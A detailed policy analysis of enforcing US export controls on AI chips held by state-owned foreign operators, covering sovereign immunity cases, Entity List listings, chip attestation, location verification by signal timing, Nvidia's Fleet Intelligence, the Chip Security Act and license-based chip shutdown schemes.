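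BIS can ignore this second stage if it only wants to penalize the operator, but the stage matters more if the United States wants to penalize the host state. BIS's November 2026 warning to countries that "tolerate evasion" seems to set a lower standard, since a government can tolerate something it never ordered. A government with officials on the operator's board would struggle to claim ignorance, though one that owns hundreds of companies through an investment fund might not have known.

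BIS can still issue an order to a state-owned operator, but it cannot expect much help from the host state in making the order binding there. The host's regulator would have to act against a company that its own government owns, and a minister could overrule the regulator.

Operators are hardest to compel when the host state owns or backs them. If the government owns the whole company, a local fine moves money from one public account to another. Prosecuting a manager would punish that person, but the manager may have followed instructions, and a trial could reveal who gave them. The host government therefore has reasons not to punish the violation, even when it privately regrets it.

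### Sovereign immunity

Under sovereign immunity, one state's courts generally do not try another state. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends this protection to companies majority-owned by a foreign state, but it has exceptions, including one for commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains.

In the leading recent case, US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, in 2019 with helping Iran evade American sanctions. They alleged that it had secretly transferred $20 billion in restricted funds and created paperwork for fake food shipments to justify some of the transfers. Halkbank pleaded not guilty and claimed immunity.

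In *Turkiye Halk Bankasi A. S., aka Halkbank v. United States*, decided on April 19, 2023, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the bank's argument that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protected it from prosecution. Seven justices concluded that the act covers only civil cases. The other two thought it also applied to criminal cases but gave no immunity for commercial activity, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Halkbank On Remand*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that on Halkbank's view, a state-owned business could threaten American national security while facing "no criminal accountability at all in U.S. courts" (Courthouse News).

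The justices left it to the appeals court in New York to decide whether common law, the older law developed by judges, still protected the bank. In October 2024, the appeals judges found that a state-owned company has no absolute common-law immunity for its commercial conduct, according to Lawfare. The Supreme Court let that decision stand a year later.

It is less clear who decides on immunity in future cases. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Second Circuit defers to executive will on application of sovereign immunity* (2024) interprets the New York decision as leaving the choice to the Justice Department. The Ninth Circuit, a California-based appeals court, put more weight on what the defendants did. In *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025), prosecutors had accused four Chinese state-owned companies of trying to steal trade secrets. The court denied the companies immunity because they did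 not perform governmental functions, and treated the executive branch's view only as additional support, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* notes that Congress could legislate a clearer standard.

An operator that rents chips to paying customers looks commercial under either approach, so immunity would probably not protect it from criminal charges. An army unit that trains its own models on the cluster would have a much stronger claim to immunity. A state-owned company that serves only ministries falls in between.

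Even if prosecutors can bring charges, they may decide not to finish the case. In March 2026, the Justice Department conditionally agreed to end its prosecution of Halkbank. The agreement bars transactions that benefit Iran and requires an outside review of the bank's compliance. Halkbank paid no fine and admitted no crime, and a judge dismissed the charges on June 17, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). The allegations against the bank therefore remain unproven.

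Jay Clayton, then the federal prosecutor in Manhattan, told the judge that the settlement with Turkey's Halkbank served "unique and extraordinary" national security and foreign policy interests, citing Turkey's help in securing the release of Israeli hostages in Gaza (TRT World's *Türkiye's Halkbank and US agree on settlement, potentially ending years of litigation*). A host state that is useful to Washington in an unrelated dispute could hope for similar treatment of its data center company.

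The Justice Department also dropped the Pangang case, and did so "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same charges again. In both cases, prosecutors spent years defeating immunity claims but did not convict any of the companies.

American prosecutors did better against individuals. An American court convicted Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a former Halkbank executive, in 2018. He served most of a 32-month sentence before returning to Turkey, and has denied wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*. The threat of arrest can matter to managers who want to travel abroad, but managers of a domestic data center can stay home if their government won't extradite them.

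### Inspur and its subsidiaries

An Entity listing avoids immunity because BIS does not have to take anyone to court. BIS can list part of a government. In March 2023, it listed Burma's Ministry of Transport and Communications for providing surveillance equipment and services to the country's military regime.

The same rule, BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023), added Inspur Group, a major Chinese cloud and server company, for allegedly acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization. BIS based the listing on this alleged conduct rather than on any state shareholding, so the same approach would work against a private national champion.

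The listing did not automatically cover Inspur's subsidiaries, which were separate legal entities. According to the law firm Fredrikson, BIS later criticized the Biden administration for leaving them free to buy technology that the parent could not. BIS closed much of the gap in March 2025, just over two years after the first listing. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) named six subsidiaries, five in China and one in Taiwan, for contributing to supercomputers for military use. It also set a policy of denial for licenses involving the subsidiaries, which is stricter than the presumption of denial for the parent.

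BIS needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" to list a company. Its statements about Inspur are official allegations rather than court findings.

Inspur Systems, a California company, changed its name to Aivres Systems after the 2023 listing and is still not on the list. Court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. IEIT is another name for one of the six subsidiaries that BIS listed in 2025. Trade records show that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

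The reported recipients included Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance. The trade records do not show that anyone illegally sent chips to China. Aivres did not respond to requests for comment from CBS News, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Is Nvidia selling advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in California?*

Under the Affiliates Rule, the US would no longer need to list most subsidiaries one by one. Entity List restrictions would extend to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, including through intermediate companies, so two listed parties with stakes of 30 and 20 percent would be enough. The rule excludes American companies, even those with a listed parent, so it would not cover Aivres (National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*). But US authorities have ordinary legal power over Aivres's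 offices and staff in California, which they lack over its parent in China.

State ownership can also leave a listed operator's sister companies outside the Affiliates Rule. Suppose the host's telecommunications ministry wholly owns both the example cluster's operator and a second data center company. If BIS lists the operator, the rule would cover the operator's subsidiaries but not the second company, because the ministry that owns it is not listed. The ministry could then order new chips through the second company, though a careful supplier should notice the connection.

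Listing the ministry would close this gap once the Affiliates Rule is in force, but it could harm people who depend on the ministry's other companies for phone service. BIS accounted for a similar problem in Burma by reviewing license applications for telecommunications infrastructure and consumer devices case by case.

The United States has suspended the rule for now as part of a trade truce with China. In return, Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). A state that controls something the United States needs can thus weaken the rules for its companies without arguing that those companies complied.

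### Purchases by public bodies

Some of the best evidence about state-linked users comes from their own paperwork. Reuters' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records. One showed that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, bought two H200 chips in October for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). The seller was a little-known Chinese company. In January, the university had also signed contracts to rent servers containing 16 H200s in total.

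Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the Entity List since 2001, and its suppliers need licenses that BIS normally denies. The records are good evidence that it bought the chips, but they do not show where the chips came from or which supplier broke American law. Some H200s could have entered China legally under the January 2026 policy before someone resold them. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters.

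At about 15,800 TPP each, the 18 chips total about 285,000 TPP, only 2 percent of the remote-access limit. But the Entity List has no minimum, so even a two-chip sale would have needed a license. The case suggests that a listing can keep a university from buying openly from American companies without preventing it from finding a domestic reseller.

Beihang University is a similar example. BIS tightened its license policy for Beihang in 2023, citing the university's contributions to China's military modernization. In April 2026, according to Reuters, it bought four Nvidia A800 chips, which are banned from export to China.

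State backing can also come through a lender. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that Shanghai Kezhan, a company with a Tokyo-based parent, borrowed 90 million yuan from a finance company owned by a Shanghai government agency. The loan documents described a server with Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. This suggests that the lender had information about restricted hardware, but not that the city government arranged its import.

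### What evidence from the chips would add

Evidence that comes directly from the chips would make the home state less reliant on a state-owned operator's records. In an early example, the Israeli security firm Lava says it found 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava used signals from Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a monitoring tool that data center operators install and sometimes leave accessible from outside.

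Lava could not establish where the chips were or how they got there. A telecom company's network also carries traffic from its customers' machines, so the finding does not prove that China Telecom bought or used the chips. Nvidia did not deny the report, but called smuggling a "nonfactor" and said investigations had found only insignificant diversion of its products.

The monitoring data was never meant as evidence, and an operator could hide it by securing the tool. Attestation would be more reliable, because outsiders could check each chip's signed statement against the manufacturer's records. If the example cluster's operator claimed it had never received a certain server, signed replies from that server's chips could disprove this. The replies would not show who was renting the chips or whether a minister had approved the rental.

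A host government that already knows about the violation learns nothing from proof that the chips are genuine, and it can accept that proof and still decline to punish its company. The evidence is more useful against people and companies outside the host state. BIS could use a chip's identity to find the original exporter, investigate the reseller and stop further deliveries through the same route.

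This still requires sales records. Bloomberg used a serial number in another company's loan documents to trace a rack in the same Shanghai data center to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack, citing company policy, and said it complied with the law. Unlike a journalist, an investigator with legal power over the manufacturer could demand the buyer's name.

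### Whether large operators have more to lose

A large state-backed operator is arguably a safer customer than a small private one. A national telecom company cannot easily close after one illegal shipment and reopen under another name, as a front company can. It may also depend on foreign banks, investors and suppliers that would avoid it after a serious violation.

The Halkbank case supports this argument, since the prosecution evidently put pressure on the bank and its government even though it never led to a conviction. According to The Straits Times, two sources said Turkish officials had proposed paying about $100 million to settle the case. The bank's shares rose more than 8 percent when the agreement became public, and Halkbank said the settlement should improve its access to foreign funding and banks.

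Williams reported in *One of the world's largest mobile networks* (2024) that many Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, preferred weaker chips that complied with US rules because they wanted to avoid legal and reputational risks and keep Nvidia's technical support. But this preference does not show how a company uses its chips. In June 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba, claiming that it had used advanced chips to help the Chinese military. Alibaba denies this and has obtained a preliminary injunction.

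The argument is weaker for state-owned operators that do most of their business at home. The cloud services of China's state-owned telecom companies mainly serve government agencies and other state-owned companies, according to *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS. An American listing is unlikely to drive these customers away.

Domestic chips can also reduce the harm from a listing. Williams reported that China Telecom had announced two language models trained on tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. MERICS considered the domestic alternatives inferior and expected the shortage of computing power to worsen, so losing American supplies would still hurt. But a government may accept that loss for a company it considers strategically important, while a private owner might not.

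BIS could examine this exposure before approving a sale to the example cluster. An operator that earns half its revenue abroad and borrows from foreign banks has good reason to protect its record. If an operator instead earns nearly all its revenue from its own government's ministries, its size alone should not reassure BIS, because the government could cover the losses from a listing and keep all 10,000 chips running.

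## How a chip proves its identity and location

An officer who identifies servers by serial number has to trust the labels. US prosecutors allege that the smugglers in the Super Micro case put manufacturer labels and serial numbers on non-working replicas, which stood in for servers already on their way to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during the inspection.

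A replica would fail attestation, which requires a working chip with the right secret key. Timing the chip's replies can also show roughly where it is. Nvidia could run both checks over the internet every day on all 10,000 chips in the example cluster and send the results to BIS, so officers would not need visas to inspect the chips in person. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to verify what happens to a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so.

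### A signed reply to a fresh challenge

Attestation uses two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The chip signs messages with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The exchange works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip and records the matching public key. Nvidia's documents place the secret key on the chip's own silicon, according to James Petrie, a computer security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).
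2. A verifier picks a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the chip. The instructions in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* use 32 bytes, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different challenges.
3. The chip signs the challenge together with a record of its settings and firmware, the built-in software that controls it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. It also checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key and that the firmware is genuine.

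Each challenge has to be new. Otherwise an operator could record one correct reply, ship the chip to China and replay it whenever a verifier asked. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, add that challenges must be unpredictable, or the operator could collect the correct replies before moving the chip.

The H100 can already prove that it is genuine Nvidia hardware through a process called attestation, which cloud customers use to check the chips they rent. The cloud company io.net's *confidential compute attestation guide* covers both the H100 and the H200. In the process it describes, the customer's machine contacts Nvidia's servers during the check. This helps the home state because a host government cannot alter Nvidia's records. But the operator must first turn on the chip's confidential computing features, and it can choose not to.

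BIS can tell from a valid signature which chip replied and what firmware it was running, but not where the chip is, because a chip can sign a challenge as well in Shenzhen as in Singapore.

### One hundred kilometers per millisecond

To find out where the chip is, the verifier measures how long the signed reply takes. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed this for AI chips in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It works because no signal can travel faster than light:

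maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to return, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 km of distance.

If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives the signed reply 2 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

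The operator could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, but that computer cannot sign the challenge as long as the chip's key stays secret. If it forwarded the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and passed back the signature, the message would still have to travel the full distance, and the relay would only add delay.

The 100 km figure applies only to fiber. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly the speed of light, which raises the limit to 150 km per millisecond. A very cautious verifier would therefore draw a 300 km circle around Singapore. Shenzhen would still be far outside it, since the fastest possible reply from there would take about 17 milliseconds.

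The chip also needs time to sign its reply. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the reply from within 200 km arrives after 7 milliseconds, and the circle's radius grows to 700 km. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then an operator who signed faster could hide extra distance in the time saved. Tee and Happel raise this problem for their own method and mention overclocking, or running a chip above its rated speed, as one way to sign faster.

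The verifier can draw a circle around each of several landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. The chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. Alternatively, the verifier can estimate distance from typical delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that use past measurements for each landmark to find the chip's most likely location.

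Estimates from typical delays are usually more precise when the operator is honest, because real internet routes are slower than the physical limit. A hostile operator can exploit the difference. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed fiber could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. For example, if the public route from Singapore to Shenzhen normally takes 50 milliseconds and a private line takes 30, a simple estimate would place the chip at 60 percent of its true distance, or about 1,560 km away. The chip's true location would still fall within the physical limit, which is 3,000 km for a 30-millisecond delay. In an uncooperative host state, BIS would do better to rely on that limit and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

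Satellite positioning is unreliable for locating chips because GPS signals often cannot get through data center walls and an operator can fake them, according to AI Frontiers.

### What a slow reply means

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls timing "one-sided evidence" because an operator can always delay a reply. A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip whose operator delayed it.

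A chip's operator can delay its replies, which matters most in a state that allows no landmark servers. Suppose smugglers have moved a chip to Shenzhen, and a server just across the border in Hong Kong challenges it. An undisturbed reply could arrive in about a millisecond, which would show that the chip is nearby. If the operator delays the reply by 50 milliseconds, it shows only that the chip is within about 5,000 km. If the operator delays every reply this way, no number of servers outside the country can prove that the chip is inside it.

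The method is therefore more useful as what Alpay and Alpay call an alibi. BIS would require the operator to show that each chip is near its approved site, and would treat failure to do so as a reason to investigate. According to AI Frontiers, deliberately delaying replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. But a damaged undersea cable could also slow the replies, and the host could blame cable damage whether or not there was any.

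BIS can sometimes check a chip's location without a server in the host state. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but no part of mainland China, so BIS could rule out smuggling to the mainland without knowing which country the chip was in.

Whether reply times can show that chips are outside restricted territory depends on geography. Suppose the example cluster's host allows no landmarks, the nearest trusted server is 600 km away in a neighboring country, and replies take 9 milliseconds because the cables do not run straight. Those replies show that all 10,000 chips are within 900 km of the server. If the nearest restricted territory is 1,500 km from the server, the chips cannot be there. If the host borders a restricted country, the 900 km circle may cover both sides of the border,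 and the chips could have crossed it without BIS noticing.

A landmark inside the host state would place the chip within a smaller circle, but Avellar and Grunewald note that whoever controls a landmark can falsify the travel times it reports. If the host compromised a server in its capital, that server could forward challenges to Shenzhen, wait for the signed replies and record each as having taken 2 milliseconds. Servers abroad locate the chip less precisely, but the host cannot alter the times they record for BIS.

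Repeated checks would help detect chips that are moved after an inspection. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. With daily challenges, BIS would have known within about a day that the chips had stopped replying, but not where they had gone.

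The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they can reply only after someone has installed and connected them. A smuggler who never installs the chips at the approved site has no location reporting to disable. BIS would need a register of which chips should be online, where and by what date, to notice that some had never connected.

When chips fail the timing test, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick some of them at random by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. As with an on-site sample, 36 random requests would probably expose an operator that had moved 8 percent of its chips. Embassy staff could then power up each chip and challenge it, in case someone had put the right serial number on the wrong chip.

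The operator might still fly a few chips back from Shenzhen within 48 hours. A host government could also forbid the operator to hand anything to an embassy, so the return request, like the end-use check, works only if the host tolerates it.

### How accurate the tests have been

Researchers have tried the method on the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration that used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a "rudimentary" prototype. Neither gives an accuracy figure. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper for mandatory tracking, claims timing can place a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). It mentions the H100 prototypes but cites no measurements from them.

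The best published figures come from related tests. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a service, focused on the United States, that locates internet addresses by measuring delays. Alpay and Alpay rented cloud servers with other Nvidia chips and compared the delays they measured with each server's claimed location. They also tested whether the delays would rule out 11 false locations around the world.

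| Test | What it located | Accuracy | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFT-PoLoc | Internet addresses | Within 100 km for much of the area | No comparable test |
| Alpay and Alpay, 30 landmarks | A server in Sofia, Bulgaria | Smallest circle 3,168 km in radius | 9 of 11 |
| Alpay and Alpay, 167 landmarks | A server with a V100 chip | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| Alpay and Alpay, 168 landmarks | A server with a B200 chip | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

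The distance to the nearest landmark explains much of the variation. The nearest landmark gave a circle of 79 km for the B200 and 298 km for the V100. In the Sofia test, the delays could not rule out Reykjavik. If a host state keeps landmarks out, the results are likely to be closer to those for Sofia or the V100 than to those for the B200.

For the B200, Alpay and Alpay timed replies from an open network port on the server, not from the chip itself. The 44 km figure therefore shows how closely timing can locate a machine in a well-connected place whose operator does not interfere. A signed reply from the chip would take longer and give a larger circle. BIS would also need landmarks it can trust. In the B200 test, the researchers discarded the result from a 169th volunteer-run device that reported an impossibly fast reply from far away, presumably because someone had registered the device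 at the wrong location.

The accuracy BIS needs depends on which places it has to tell apart. An error of 270 km is acceptable for showing that chips in Kuala Lumpur are not in China. But even 44 km is too much for showing whether chips are in Singapore or in the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait.

Tee and Happel tested another way to identify a chip, in case someone steals its key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Tee and Happel ran a program in which parts of the chip race to update a counter, and used the order in which the parts finished as a fingerprint. On 24 H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 percent.

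The fingerprint is currently far too slow for checking location by timing, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that duration varies by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km, enough to hide a move from Singapore to Shenzhen. The researchers call it a proof of concept and have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after a chip has traveled or aged.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost less than $1 million and a worldwide network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure assumes 500 servers at $25,000 each. At that price, ten extra landmarks around one uncooperative host state would cost $250,000 a year, if the neighboring countries agreed to have them.

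### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that includes a form of both checks. It introduced the service in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings from the chips to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

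Nvidia's tool estimates a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers. A company official said the estimate would be about as good as those from other internet services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could identify which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

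Fleet Intelligence would be weaker on the example cluster's H100s than on newer chips. TecnoAndroid reports that it runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers signed attestation only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. BIS would therefore receive readings from the operator's servers with no signature to show that they came from the right chips. The H100 can already sign challenges through Nvidia's separate attestation tools, so Nvidia could probably add signed attestation for it to Fleet Intelligence.

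Until recently, Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that want to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, Nvidia announced a wider requirement that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States use the service to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

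Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence service covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is ten times the size of the example cluster, but less than the 140,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024, by an estimate the CAIS Action Fund cites. Such estimates are very uncertain, and AI Frontiers gives a range for the same year from tens of thousands to a million. The chips that Fleet Intelligence covers mostly belong to customers who agreed to install it, so the total doesn't measure how well the service would catch an operator who wanted to cheat.

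In its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. It also disclosed no penalties (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), though it could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that removed the program. The requirement seems to miss some of the hardest cases, because a ministry or a state-owned telecom company that runs its own chips may not count as a neocloud.

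A disclosure ban could force neoclouds to choose between obeying BIS and obeying their host, as some cloud providers already must. Fleet Intelligence sends data about the operator's equipment to an American company, which will use it to satisfy an American agency. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors, according to TRT World.

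Under this arrangement, Nvidia checks its own customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2026 that the company had studied Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. BIS could verify such a claim itself if it chose the challenges, timed the replies from its own landmarks and used Nvidia only to confirm the signatures.

### The Chip Security Act

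Congress is close to requiring some kind of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version days later. The bill covers advanced AI chips in export control categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS. Its original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on these chips (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

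A later draft, filed with the House Rules Committee in July 2025, accepts timing, periodic on-site audits, and certifications by American-headquartered companies that keep control of their chips. The CAIS Action Fund says the alternatives to timing answer the industry's complaint that many data centers have no outside network connection. These alternatives work well for an American company with its own staff on site. But a host state can prevent on-site audits by blocking visits, which is the problem tracking was supposed to solve.

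An August 2025 version of the act, also filed with the House Rules Committee, requires a chip to have the security mechanism before it is exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. That wording would have little effect on 10,000 chips already installed in the example cluster. Nvidia could offer the operator a firmware update, but the operator would have to install it.

The act would require exporters to report credible information that a chip had reached the wrong place or user, but it would not require anyone to stop the chip from working. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the text cannot be read to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", meaning a remote shutdown or a block on use outside an approved area.

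The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach it to the final defense package, and the last committee chairman who had to approve this did so on December 3. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the text had changed little, and the department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress has passed a defense package every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one in early December 2026, so the act was not yet law.

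The chip industry has opposed the act for most of that time. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first, Transformer reported. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review.

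The association's concern about testing is reasonable, since nobody has published results from a large number of chips whose operators were trying to cheat. Its claim that the requirements may be unworkable is harder to defend now that Nvidia is making its own location tool compulsory for some customers. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia said in 2025 that it was technically feasible to develop a system that reports a chip's location.

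In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that having chips signal their location was the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae. The other listed options are inspections and sworn statements from companies. MIT Technology Review also considered signaling the hardest option to evade. Sworn statements are worth little if the host state will not prosecute operators for lying.

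Even if the act becomes law and BIS detects a diverted chip, the chip will keep running. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating license before going online.

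## Chips that need a renewed license to run

An operating license is a small signed file that a chip needs to keep running normally. It gives one chip an allowance of time or computing, and the operator has to load a new file when the allowance runs out. It is separate from the export license for shipping the chip. BIS could shut down the example cluster without the host state's cooperation if it stopped issuing operating licenses.

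A cut-off works only on chips with a built-in license check. The H100 does not have one, so the example figures in this section are calculated as if Nvidia had added one before delivery.

### How a chip checks its license

CNAS and RAND both proposed the technique in January 2024. CNAS wanted each chip to have a dedicated security module, a protected component that can block the rest of the chip from operating. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simpler version that runs in the chip's existing firmware. It needs a device ID, a public key belonging to the regulator, and a counter that can only go up. The design works as follows:

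1. The regulator writes a license with the chip's device ID, a license number and an allowance, and signs it with a secret key.
2. When the chip starts up, it confirms that its firmware is genuine and looks for a license in its memory.
3. It checks that the signature is valid, that the device ID is its own, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
4. If the license passes, the chip records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
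5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip looks for another license, and if it finds none, it stops computing and displays an error.

The device ID prevents the operator from running all 10,000 chips on one license, and the counter prevents it from loading an old license again.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. His sample license allows 10¹⁵ of them. At about 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100, it would last about a week:

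10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip checks the license itself, without having to contact a server. The operator can receive the license file by email, or on physical media, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests for chips that check in through human intermediaries.

A chip that needs a renewed license fails closed, meaning that it stops when a required renewal does not arrive. Blocking the regulator's messages therefore only brings the shutdown closer. A remote kill switch, by contrast, relies on a stop command from the maker, which an operator who expects it can block by unplugging the network cable.

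The host state can still refuse to let such chips into the country. Once they are running, though, the home state can stop them by declining to sign a new license, without sending anyone or anything across the border. Because the home state acts only on its own territory, this should be easier to defend under the *Lotus* rule than switching off a machine abroad. A host government might reply that the effect is the same.

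### How much computing is left after a cut-off

Chips that already have a license keep running until it expires. Suppose every chip in the example cluster gets a 90-day license, and the expiry dates are spread evenly. On the day BIS stops signing, the average chip has 45 days left:

10,000 × 90 ÷ 2 = 450,000 chip-days

With 7-day licenses, only 35,000 chip-days are left. If the chips work at 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, the 450,000 chip-days left with 90-day licenses come to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. After a cut-off, the operator could therefore do about 15 percent of a run of that size with 90-day licenses, but only about 1 percent with 7-day licenses.

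Short licenses are harder on honest operators, who need more of them and have less time to fix a problem. A compromise is to let each chip hold one spare license:

| | 90-day licenses | 7-day licenses | 7-day licenses, one spare per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-days left after a cut-off | 450,000 | 35,000 | 105,000 |
| Licenses needed per year | About 41,000 | About 521,000 | About 521,000 |
| Chips that stop if the licensing service fails for 3 days | About 330 | About 4,300 | None |

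Even 330 stopped chips can be a serious problem, because a training job that uses thousands of chips may halt when a few drop out. With one spare license per chip, the cluster could survive a week without new ones, and BIS would still limit the operator to less than a quarter of the computing that 90-day licenses allow. Software could handle most of the half a million renewals.

A power cut is worse for the operator in Petrie's design, because a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current license. All 10,000 chips would need new licenses at once. If BIS had stopped issuing licenses, the same feature would help it, since any chip that lost power and had no spare license would stay off.

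An operator who expects trouble could try to collect licenses in advance. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. But his meter counts clock cycles, and an idle chip usually runs at a lower clock speed, so a "90-day" allowance can last much longer than 90 days. The operator would gain no extra computing this way but could save some for later. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that the operator could not set back.

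The length of the license may matter less than the time BIS takes to act. If BIS needs ten months to discover a violation, the cluster will have done about 3 million chip-days of work before anyone stops signing its licenses. Giving the operator 30 days to contest the decision while its chips keep running would add another 300,000. Seven-day licenses would prevent little of this work.

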